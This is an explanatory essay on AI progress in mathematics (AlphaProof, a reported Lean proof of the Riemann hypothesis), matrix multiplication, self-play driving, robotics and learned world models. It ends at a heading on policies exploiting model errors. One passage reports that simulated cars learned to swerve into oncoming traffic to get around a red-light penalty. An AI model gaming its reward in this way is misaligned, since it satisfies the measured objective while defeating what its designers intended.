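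In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five of some 600 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, and together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof practised for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved, whereas contestants had nine hours for the whole competition.

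Extra computation helped AlphaProof, but the gains required very large increases. On a collection of past olympiad problems, it solved about 33% with two minutes of chip time per problem and 44% with 12 hours. It solved 58% after spending 500 chip-days per problem practicing on variants of each one, which was 360,000 times as much computation as the two-minute attempts used.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof needed pretraining on human work and problems supplied by people. A proof checker can only check an attempted proof of a given theorem. It doesn't identify which theorems are worth attempting, though some newer systems try to do this by generating their own. Supporters of the simulation explanation can therefore argue that mathematics lacked part of what Go had, because it had an exact verifier for decades but no large set of formal problems at the right level of difficulty.

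That argument weakened a year later. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the next olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs in ordinary language that people graded. Verifiers may have played a part in their training, but the models didn't use Lean during the competition. They read the problems in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate them into Lean.

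### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any complex number *s* with a real part above 1,

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of *s*. The hypothesis says that wherever the function equals zero and the real part of *s* lies between 0 and 1, that real part is exactly ½. If so, prime numbers follow their expected average spacing about as closely as possible.

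On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Volunteers had checked that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the underlying logic is valid. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two of them have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

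The verifier was essential because almost nobody could follow the argument. Lean let people confirm that the proof was right before anyone understood why. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who found Alpöge's short explanation incomprehensible and said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Alpöge contributed much more than a request for a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of linked transformations, and that Claude suggested how many to use. He had been preparing to work on the hypothesis since his student days. But he says Claude was far ahead of him by the end,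 and that he doesn't yet understand every part of the proof.

His account is the only one, and it leaves out much that would help explain the success. He hasn't revealed his prompts or how much compute he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. The announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. No public account explains how Anthropic trained the model, including whether it practised on Lean proofs, who or what chose its problems, or how the company divided compute between pretraining and RL. The proof therefore shows how far AI has come in mathematics, but not whether algorithms, hardware or simulation accounts for the earlier delay.

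An earlier result is better documented. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and reviewed one another's work. His later messages were mostly encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

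In this case the human supplied persistence and almost no mathematics. The new ingredient combined several existing results, two from recent papers, and wide reading makes that kind of connection possible. A program that had learned only from the axioms would first have had to rediscover everything in those papers. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis, and Alpöge's later proof took a different route.

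Most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it with several tools and found no errors. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all of the new code, with people giving direction and advice. Lean made this easy to attempt because Claude could use it to check immediately whether a shortened argument still worked.

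Mathematicians have since begun to write the argument out in ordinary language, with a lot of help from AI. At the end of November, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported no known fundamental error, but no one had yet completed an independent human review of these written versions. Claude may not have been the only one to find a proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft without AI, which mathematicians are still examining. If the draft is correct, the problem was within reach of a human working alone in 2026.

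### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving grows when a computer splits large matrices into blocks and applies his method repeatedly, so multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.81 operations instead of *n*³.

In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for such shortcuts into a game for AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero. A three-dimensional grid of numbers, or tensor *T*, describes which products of entries a correct method has to add up. A method with *R* multiplications corresponds to writing this tensor as a sum of *R* simple pieces:

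*T* = **u**₁⊗**v**₁⊗**w**₁ + … + **u**_R⊗**v**_R⊗**w**_R

The program starts with *T*. On each turn it chooses three lists of numbers, **u**, **v** and **w**, and subtracts the piece they form from what is left of *T*. It loses a point per turn and finishes when only zeros remain, so the shortest game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, the three lists contain 48 numbers in total, and if each can be any whole number from −2 to 2, there are about 10³³ possible moves per turn.

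AlphaTensor trained without an opponent, both on its own games and on an unlimited supply of puzzles with known solutions. The researchers made each puzzle by adding together randomly chosen pieces, and those pieces were the solution. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The previous record, 49, came from applying Strassen's method twice and had stood for half a century. In the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor also reduced the number for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96.

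Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had reduced AlphaTensor's 5×5 method to 95 multiplications. They then developed a much simpler technique, a random walk that makes small changes to a valid method and looks for chances to merge two multiplications into one. It improved on AlphaTensor's results for some matrix sizes. As with Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing in backgammon, a simple search did surprisingly well once the problem was in a convenient form. Some of the credit for AlphaTensor's success therefore belongs to the game its designers invented rather than to the learning algorithm.

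DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, works on problems outside games for which people can supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini, Google's language model, generates changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions are changed further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. It also found a faster way to run some of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%.

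AlphaTensor learned by playing, while AlphaEvolve relied on Gemini, a language model whose parameters stayed fixed throughout the search. Gemini had already learned from pretraining what useful changes to a program look like, so no one had to design a special game or train a new network for each kind of problem. AlphaEvolve still needed the scoring program to separate the few good suggestions from the many bad ones.

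### Was pretraining a better method or more compute?

Exact simulation wasn't enough in any of these domains. In Montezuma's Revenge and Nim, the evidence suggests the method was the obstacle. Mathematics is harder to judge because the improvement followed pretraining, which is both a technique and a way of using compute.

GPT-f helps to separate the two. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text. With 700 million parameters and just under 300 billion tokens, GPT-f's pretraining comes to about 15 petaflop/s-days, around a fiftieth of what OpenAI used for OpenAI Five. Several companies could have afforded this in 2018. They had the Transformer and plenty of mathematical text, but they didn't know that training on it would help a program to prove theorems. So the method was the main obstacle to the first gains.

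The later gains took far more compute. AlphaProof's main RL stage used about 80,000 chip-days, compared with about 7,000 for AlphaZero's Go training on much slower chips. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of compute on a set of mathematics problems in September 2026, a week before it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. GPT-f's recipe would not have led to such results on a 2020 budget, and someone who discovered it ten years earlier would have had to wait for the hardware.

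Pretraining also gave models the mathematics that people had already written down, a contribution separate from algorithms and hardware. More compute lets a model absorb more written knowledge but can't replace it where it doesn't exist, as with most manual skills.

A fairer test of the hardware explanation would be to train an AlphaZero-style prover from random parameters with the compute of a 2026 language model. It could use Lean and AlphaProof's 80 million statements, but no human proofs or text. If it matched AlphaProof, compute had been the limit. If it levelled off well below AlphaProof, as the small experiments of 2018 suggest it might, no realistic amount of compute would have made up for the lack of human proofs and text. Nobody has published such an experiment, and a company that already has a good language model has little reason to pay for one.

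## Domains for which engineers built a simulator

Driving, walking and handling objects had no exact simulator, so engineers had to build simulators for them. If simulation was the main obstacle, an existing learning method should have succeeded soon after a usable simulator appeared. Driving is a good first case because it used PPO, the 2017 algorithm that OpenAI had used for Dota 2.

### Learning to drive by self-play

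CARLA, an open driving simulator from 2017, draws streets in enough detail for simulated cameras, which makes it too slow for large-scale self-play. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's GIGAFLOW, a simulator without cameras. It gives each simulated driver the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with points that mark the lanes and road edges.

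The driving simulator was fast because it didn't render images. One computer with eight GPUs ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, about 360,000 times faster than real time. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The team estimated a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at under $8,000.

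In GIGAFLOW, a single network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It earns reward for reaching a series of destinations and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and jerky driving. Each road user gets its own random weights for these rewards, so some are cautious and a few will drive into oncoming traffic. Road users can't see each other's weights, so they have to learn to handle any of these driving styles. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, Vinitsky, one of GIGAFLOW's designers, said that for the first ten hours or so the cars just crash into each other and drive off the road. Crashed cars stop where they are, so the others learn to drive around obstacles.

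The team made one notable change to PPO, discarding up to 80% of the experience because the system could learn little from it, as when a car drove uneventfully in a straight line. Vinitsky said they scaled up the amount of experience. Eight A100 chips, the type the team reports using, could do at most about 25 petaflop/s-days of calculation in ten days, around a thirtieth of what OpenAI Five used in 2019. The compute and most of the method had been available for years, so the fast simulator was probably the deciding factor.

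The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on CARLA and on two benchmarks built from recorded traffic, nuPlan and Waymax, although it was trained without human driving data. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the team judged only five of them both avoidable and the policy's fault. These results are impressive, but the team assessed the collisions itself, and the policy had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps. nuPlan is also easier than it looks. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions gets a competitive score on a widely used set of nuPlan scenarios.

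In GIGAFLOW's simulator, the policy drove an average of three million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres. But all the other cars in that test were copies of the same policy, set to put safety first. Like a Hanabi program's score with partners from its own training run, the figure doesn't measure how well the policy handles unfamiliar partners, which on the road are other drivers.

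Apple's team worked "entirely in simulation", according to its paper, and largely left out perception, which means using cameras and other sensors to work out where everything is. Vinitsky thought a policy trained this way might drive reasonably well on a real road, but advised, "don't take the safety driver out".

### Driving among people

Distelzweig, Vinitsky and colleagues tested how well self-play prepares a policy for unfamiliar drivers. They collected 1,000 difficult situations from recorded traffic, such as merges and blocked lanes, and filled the road with different kinds of traffic. A score of 100 means reaching every destination safely and driving well on the way.

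| Program being tested | Traffic trained by self-play | Traffic that follows simple rules | Replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based program | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Program that imitates people | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| Self-play and rules combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 |

The researchers conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with, but the table only partly supports this. The self-play policy scored 35% lower among replayed human drivers than among other self-play drivers, but the rule-based program's score was also 29% lower, though it had not trained with other drivers. Replayed drivers can't brake or make room for another car, which makes the test harder for almost every policy. Only the imitation policy scored higher among them, presumably because it acts as if other drivers will behave like people.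 Even there, the self-play policy scored slightly higher than the imitation policy.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried to build on GIGAFLOW's approach and found that the details matter. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to run them on a real car. On three sets of CARLA routes, these policies had driving scores of 17 to 30, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. They had far less practice than GIGAFLOW, between 57 and 630 simulated years, and some of their problems came from the traffic rules.

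The team marked red lights as lines across the lane entering a junction, with a penalty for crossing them. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane to go around the line, but most of the red-light violations occurred because CARLA and the team's simulator used different criteria for when a car has passed the light. The reward included nothing for obeying stop signs, which Vinitsky called "a human concept", so the cars also ignored them when nobody was coming.

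One way to teach simulated cars human driving habits is to add more reward terms. GIGAFLOW needed nine, each tuned separately, according to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their own method used a task reward only for arriving safely, with a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. They then trained a second policy to imitate a small sample of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it, much as Dizdarević and colleagues did in Hanabi. This penalty applies in whatever situations the self-play policy reaches, so the imitation policy can guide it even in situations missing from the human sample.

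When trained with 30 minutes of human driving data, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios with replayed traffic, down from 2.1% for pure self-play. A program that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of human driving caused a collision in 1.6%. But adding the 30 minutes of human data also made the policy leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%. The replayed drivers couldn't react, so nobody yet knows whether live drivers would find the policy easier to share a road with. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a similar method that uses a large model of human driving instead of a small sample.

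Other researchers have started to add camera input back to self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that draws every vehicle as a plain box. The researchers first train a policy by self-play, giving it exact positions, then use it to teach a second policy that gets only the drawings. Finally, they retrain the part of the network that processes images on pairs of simulated and real pictures, without changing the part that plans the route. On a photorealistic test, the resulting system scored 38.5, about the same as the 38.1 scored by the best system they list that learned from human drivers.

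*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a small fleet driving in real traffic with a policy trained partly by self-play and without human demonstrations. Separate software detects the surrounding cars and the lanes, and the policy drives. Xiaomi provides a video from a crowded city road but does not report distances, collisions or how often a person had to take over. On the nuPlan benchmark, adding self-play had made little difference, which Xiaomi attributes to the benchmark's simple traffic. As recently as April, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) described real-world use of simulation-trained driving policies as limited. Companies that run driverless taxis have far more experience on the road, but Vinitsky said that most of the industry had switched to imitating human drivers.

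### Walking, drone racing and plasma

When a policy leaves the simulator, it meets the reality gap. The commonest remedy is randomised physics, which researchers call domain randomisation. Engineers don't try to find the exact friction, mass and motor strength, but draw new values for every episode. Training then looks for the policy *π* that maximises

𝔼*_ξ* [*J*(*π*, *ξ*)]

where *ξ* stands for one set of physical values and *J* is the average score with those values. The real world then only has to fall somewhere within the range that the policy has practised on.

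The Tartu team varied the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% without including the variation in the policy's inputs. When they left this variation out, their cars steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. However, a policy that has to handle every possible road surface needs more training and may drive more cautiously than one that receives the surface type as an input.

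A second remedy is to measure the simulator's errors and correct them. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Software could simulate its rigid legs well enough, but its springy motors didn't behave as the equations predicted. The researchers recorded the motors for a few minutes, trained a small network to predict their force, and put the network into the simulator. The robot then ran about 25% faster than its previous record and could get up after a fall.

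In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues at the same university trained ANYmal to walk without cameras over rigid simulated hills and steps. The real robot also coped with mud, snow and running water, none of which were in the simulator. It estimated the terrain from the recent movements of its joints and corrected itself at every step, which keeps small errors from growing. By 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues could simulate thousands of these robots on a single graphics chip and use PPO to train them to walk on uneven ground in 20 minutes.

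Drone racing allows a direct comparison with people. Pilots steer small drones through a series of gates, using the view from an onboard camera. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich used PPO to train a program called Swift in a simulator, which took less than an hour on one workstation. After a few flights with the real drone, they compared its flight with the simulator's predictions and fitted corrections for errors in the forces on the drone and in its estimate of its own position. They then trained Swift a little longer in the corrected simulator. In 2023 they reported that Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time on the track.

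The drones were closely matched, so a difference in hardware can't explain the result. But Swift had trained on the course without an opponent, and four of its ten losses involved a collision with the other drone, which self-play might have taught it to avoid. It also flew only one track, indoors, in steady light.

Plasma control has no opponent. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that holds plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a magnetic field. The tokamak in Lausanne has 19 control coils, and a controller has to adjust their voltages thousands of times a second to keep the plasma off the walls. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy in a simulator that calculates how the magnetic field and the plasma affect each other. They varied the plasma properties they were unsure of, copied the delays of the real power supplies,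 and steered training away from conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. They reported in 2022 that the policy ran on the real machine without further training, held the plasma in several shapes, and kept two separate plasmas going at once.

Conventional controllers could already hold most of those plasma shapes, so this was a success for control engineering more than a superhuman feat. Those controllers take much more work to design, while the new method needed only a description of the goal. Physicists had been simulating plasmas in this way for decades, but a suitable learning method arrived only shortly before this success, so plasma control supports the algorithmic explanation.

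### Table tennis

A table tennis robot has about half a second to see the ball, judge its spin and return it. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot trained largely in simulation won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. The researchers alternated between simulated practice and real matches, and after each round they updated the simulator with the shots people had played. This addressed a part of the reality gap that comes from opponents rather than physics, since engineers can't easily predict how people will play.

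Sony's robot Ace is much stronger. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that it won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 and lost both matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that it won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals. In December it beat three of four new opponents, losing only to a professional, and Sony says it beat professionals again in March 2026. These are very few matches, but the robot has clearly improved.

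Opponents of Ace, Sony's table tennis robot, won points mostly with fast topspin and hit their winning shots harder than their average ones. Ace's winning shots were about as strong as its others, which suggests that it wins more by variety and placement than by power. Sony had limited the arm's speed and reach to those of a skilled athlete. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said in the Los Angeles Times article *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that a robot could otherwise win by hitting the ball faster than anyone can return it.

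Sony's table tennis robot Ace learned by model-free RL, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*. It improved through practice without first building a predictive model of the game. But its success is hard to credit to the learning method or to simulation alone, because Sony also gave it equipment unlike anything a human player has: a custom arm with eight joints, nine cameras around the court, and three more vision systems to measure the ball's spin.

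The twelve teams' robots in the table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 depended even more on outside help. None of them used onboard vision. Ten motion-capture cameras around the table supplied all their information about the ball, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Sensing is therefore at least part of the obstacle in this sport.

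### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known attempt to apply the same recipe to handling objects. In the first version, from 2018, a human-like hand with five fingers turned a wooden block to one chosen orientation after another. OpenAI trained one policy with randomised physics and another without, and counted how many turns in a row each managed on the real hand before it dropped the block or got stuck. The median was 13 with randomised physics and zero without. The hand, the task and the learning algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the simulator. Training with randomised physics took about 100 simulated years of practice, compared with three years without it.

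The Rubik's cube followed in 2019. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to turn them with one hand. OpenAI automated the randomisation, so the range of sizes, weights and friction widened whenever the policy had mastered the current range. Training took about 13,000 simulated years, more than GIGAFLOW's 9,500. Yet the best policy succeeded in only six of ten attempts at a moderately scrambled cube, which needed 15 turns, and in two of ten at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. It often dropped the cube in the failed attempts. Its best results also required a cube with built-in sensors that reported the position of each face.

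These results are less discouraging than they look, because a hand that completes most of its turns can still fail often at a job that requires many. If it completes each turn with probability *q*, it completes 26 turns in a row with probability *q*²⁶, so two successes in ten correspond to a *q* of about 94%. To finish the hardest scrambles nine times in ten, the hand would have to complete 99.6% of its turns.

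### Why contact is hard to simulate

A walking robot touches the ground with a few feet, while a cube in a hand may touch the fingers and palm in a dozen places, and each contact starts, slips or breaks within milliseconds. Each possible contact point is open, sticking or sliding at any moment, so a robot with four feet has 3⁴, or 81, combinations, and a hand with ten possible contact points has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The forces change abruptly between combinations, so a simulator that is slightly wrong about when a finger slips may soon have the cube in entirely the wrong place.

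Even a simple grasp depends on numbers that nobody knows exactly. Two fingers that press on opposite sides of an object, each with force *N*, can hold it up only if

2*μN* ≥ *mg*

where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *mg* is the object's weight. A 200-gram cup weighs about two newtons. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least two newtons, but if it's really 0.4, the fingers need 2.5. A policy that learns to press with 2.2 newtons will hold the cup every time in the simulator and drop it every time in the kitchen.

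Randomised physics solves this by teaching the hand to press hard enough for the slipperiest cup. But a grip that is safe for any cup may crush a ripe tomato. When no single grip suits every case, the robot has to find out which case it's dealing with. People do that partly by feeling an object begin to slip. Simulating that sense requires modelling how soft fingertips stretch and press against the object, as well as the sensors inside them. OpenAI's hand had touch sensors, but the team got better results with a few signals it could simulate well than with a richer set it couldn't.

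Soft objects such as towels add to the difficulty of simulating a robot hand, and most of the recent successes involve rigid objects. In late 2025, Tairan He and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk between tables, putting one object down and picking up another. It repeated this for up to 54 rounds using its own camera. Around the same time, Haoru Xue and colleagues trained one to open many kinds of door, and it was up to 31.7% faster than people who controlled the same machine remotely. Anthropic's video of a robot solving a puzzle cube gives no success rate to compare with OpenAI's two in ten. Most of the robots that fold laundry learned from recordings of people controlling real robots and did not rely mainly on a simulator.

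### Are the hands to blame?

Some roboticists think that better simulators would not be enough because robot bodies are too crude. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued this in a 2025 essay on why today's humanoids won't learn dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robot hands have few sensors or none. Brooks pointed to a demonstration in which a person with numbed fingertips could still light a match, but fumbled badly and took several times as long, even though only their sense of touch had changed.

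Remote control can test this argument, because a person operating a robot through its own cameras and grippers replaces the software while the body stays the same. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University built a two-armed robot called Mobile ALOHA from fairly cheap parts, with simple pincers and no sense of touch. People controlling it could cook a meal and tidy a kitchen, so its body was good enough for those tasks. If the robot fails at them on its own, it lacks either the right training or the right algorithm. Xue's results with doors support the same conclusion, since the policy and the human operators used the same body.

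Remote control doesn't show that the hardware is adequate for every task. Operators are slow, and sight helps them little in finding a key at the bottom of a bag. A robot probably needs a sense of touch for that. But better sensors won't help a policy trained in simulation if the simulator can't produce realistic readings for them, as OpenAI's unused touch sensors illustrate. For fine handwork, the limits of hardware and simulation are therefore hard to separate.

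### How soon success followed the simulator

In driving, walking and drone racing, fairly ordinary learning methods worked soon after engineers made the simulator fast enough or corrected its main errors. The length of the delay depends on what counts as a usable simulator, but engineers did not need to wait for one that was accurate in every respect. CARLA existed for eight years before GIGAFLOW and was far more realistic, but GIGAFLOW succeeded with a cruder simulation of the road because speed mattered more. Training ANYmal to walk required an accurate model of its motors but not of mud.

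Researchers also chose many of these tasks because they looked feasible. Vinitsky considers controlling a car easier than controlling a humanoid robot, because engineers already know how to make a wheeled vehicle follow a path. He also thinks roads, laws and customs constrain human driving more than people assume.

This kind of selection can't explain the results of experiments that changed the simulator and kept the task. OpenAI's robot hand went from zero turns to 13 with randomised physics, and the Tartu cars couldn't make progress in CARLA until their simulator varied the steering. These experiments are small, but they are better evidence for the simulation explanation than the list of famous successes. The Rubik's cube result supports that explanation less clearly. OpenAI had a fast simulator, randomised physics and more simulated experience than GIGAFLOW, but the result was still unreliable,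 either because the simulator modelled contact inaccurately or because the method learned too little from 13,000 years of practice.

Among these successes, only the driving policies clearly owe much to self-play. Swift raced against the clock, and the walking robots and the plasma controller had no rival to beat. Training in a simulator spread from games to machines more than self-play did. An opponent that improves alongside the learner has so far been most useful in settings with other drivers.

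## Learned simulators and learning without a simulator

Nobody has written good software for simulating a damp towel or an annoyed customer. Engineers wouldn't have to write a simulator by hand if a program could learn one from recordings, and they wouldn't need one at all if programs could learn well enough from records or from practice in the real world.

Researchers call a learned simulator a world model. Developers may report that its images look right, that its predictions match what really happens, or that a policy trained inside it performs well in the actual environment. Only the last result shows directly that the model can replace a simulator for training.

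### MuZero and Dreamer

AlphaZero used the written rules of Go to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with three learned functions in a program called MuZero:

*s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

**p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The function *h* turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, *s*⁰. The function *g* takes that list and an imagined action *a*, predicts the reward and produces the next list. The function *f* takes any list and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end. Training runs the model five steps along recorded games and corrects errors in the predicted rewards, moves and outcomes. The numbers in *s* need not describe the board, so the model can leave out whatever doesn't affect play.

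In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with less computation per position. Although it trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, it matched a search that used the exact rules when both had ten seconds. In Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations hardly helped, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

However, MuZero learned all this by playing the real games, including 20 billion frames of Atari. A robot that learned the same way would need an enormous amount of physical practice first.

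The Dreamer programs practise inside the learned model itself. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. It still needed up to 100 million steps in the real game to learn its model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed that requirement. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

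1. **Prediction.** A network learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. **Imitation.** The network learns to copy the players, and to predict when a task such as making a pickaxe has succeeded.
3. **Imagined practice.** The policy acts inside the world model, and the predicted successes supply the reward.

Dreamer 4 first played the real game when the researchers tested it. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour episodes, or about seven, even though the researchers told it which intermediate tasks to attempt and in what order. Experienced players find them in about 20 minutes. Dreamer 4 still made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a program that started from a pretrained vision-language model and learned only by imitating people. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps.

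To check the model more directly, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In a large version of Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft, the person completed five. After the person placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in a large structure the person hadn't built. It had learned what usually appears in Minecraft videos better than it had learned the effects of particular actions.

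Video with recorded actions is much scarcer than ordinary video. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 the actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, it kept 85% to 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure of accuracy. If this also holds for robots, a world model could learn most of what it needs from ordinary video.

### Interactive video worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a video world from a written description and let the user move through it. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe a version that runs at 24 frames a second and retains what it has shown for up to a minute. To test whether an agent could use such worlds, they had SIMA, an agent for virtual worlds, pursue goals inside them. They reported no gain in SIMA's skill from the experience.

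Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, includes a robotics demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon writes the steps of a plan and Genie 4 draws a robot carrying them out. This does not show that a real robot could follow the plan. The announcement gives no figures for physical accuracy or for how well a policy trained in Genie 4 performs, and it acknowledges that objects may drift and that interactions between several agents remain difficult. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* points out that a model can draw a convincing ball rolling down a hill without having learned any physics.

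In February 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3. The model generates camera images and lidar readings, which are laser measurements of distance. Engineers can replay a recorded drive and simulate what would have happened if the car hadn't yielded, or add a tornado or an elephant. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo was using these simulations to train its cars for unusual situations.

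Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by then, so the company has plenty of recordings of ordinary traffic to compare with the model's predictions. It has far fewer recordings of rare events, such as encounters with elephants, so realism is hardest to check in the situations where a learned simulator would be most useful. The announcement calls the simulations highly realistic but doesn't report how closely they match reality or whether they improved the cars' driving.

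### Predicting how real robots perform

Robotics researchers have measured more carefully how well learned simulators match reality, mainly because testing policies on real robots is slow. They run a policy in a video world model and compare the predicted success with the policy's success on a real robot. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

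*RoboWorld* (2026) did this for eight policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots. The model's scores had a 0.989 correlation with the real ones, and the whole comparison took 100 hours on one advanced chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 540 trials. In that test, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first camera image, so the policy never had to react to the model's mistakes.

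These results are a large improvement on late 2025, when *PolaRiS* (2025) found that a video model clearly misranked policies across varied real tasks. But predicted success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong, for example if a model adds 20 points to every policy's rate. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that predicted and real success rates don't always match, though the predictions still help researchers rank policies.

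When the rates do differ, the world models tend to be too optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two models on three simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, and both made the tasks look easier than they were. According to *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the main reason is that world models learn mostly from demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, so their training data rarely includes failures such as a cup slipping out of a gripper.

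### How a policy exploits a model's errors

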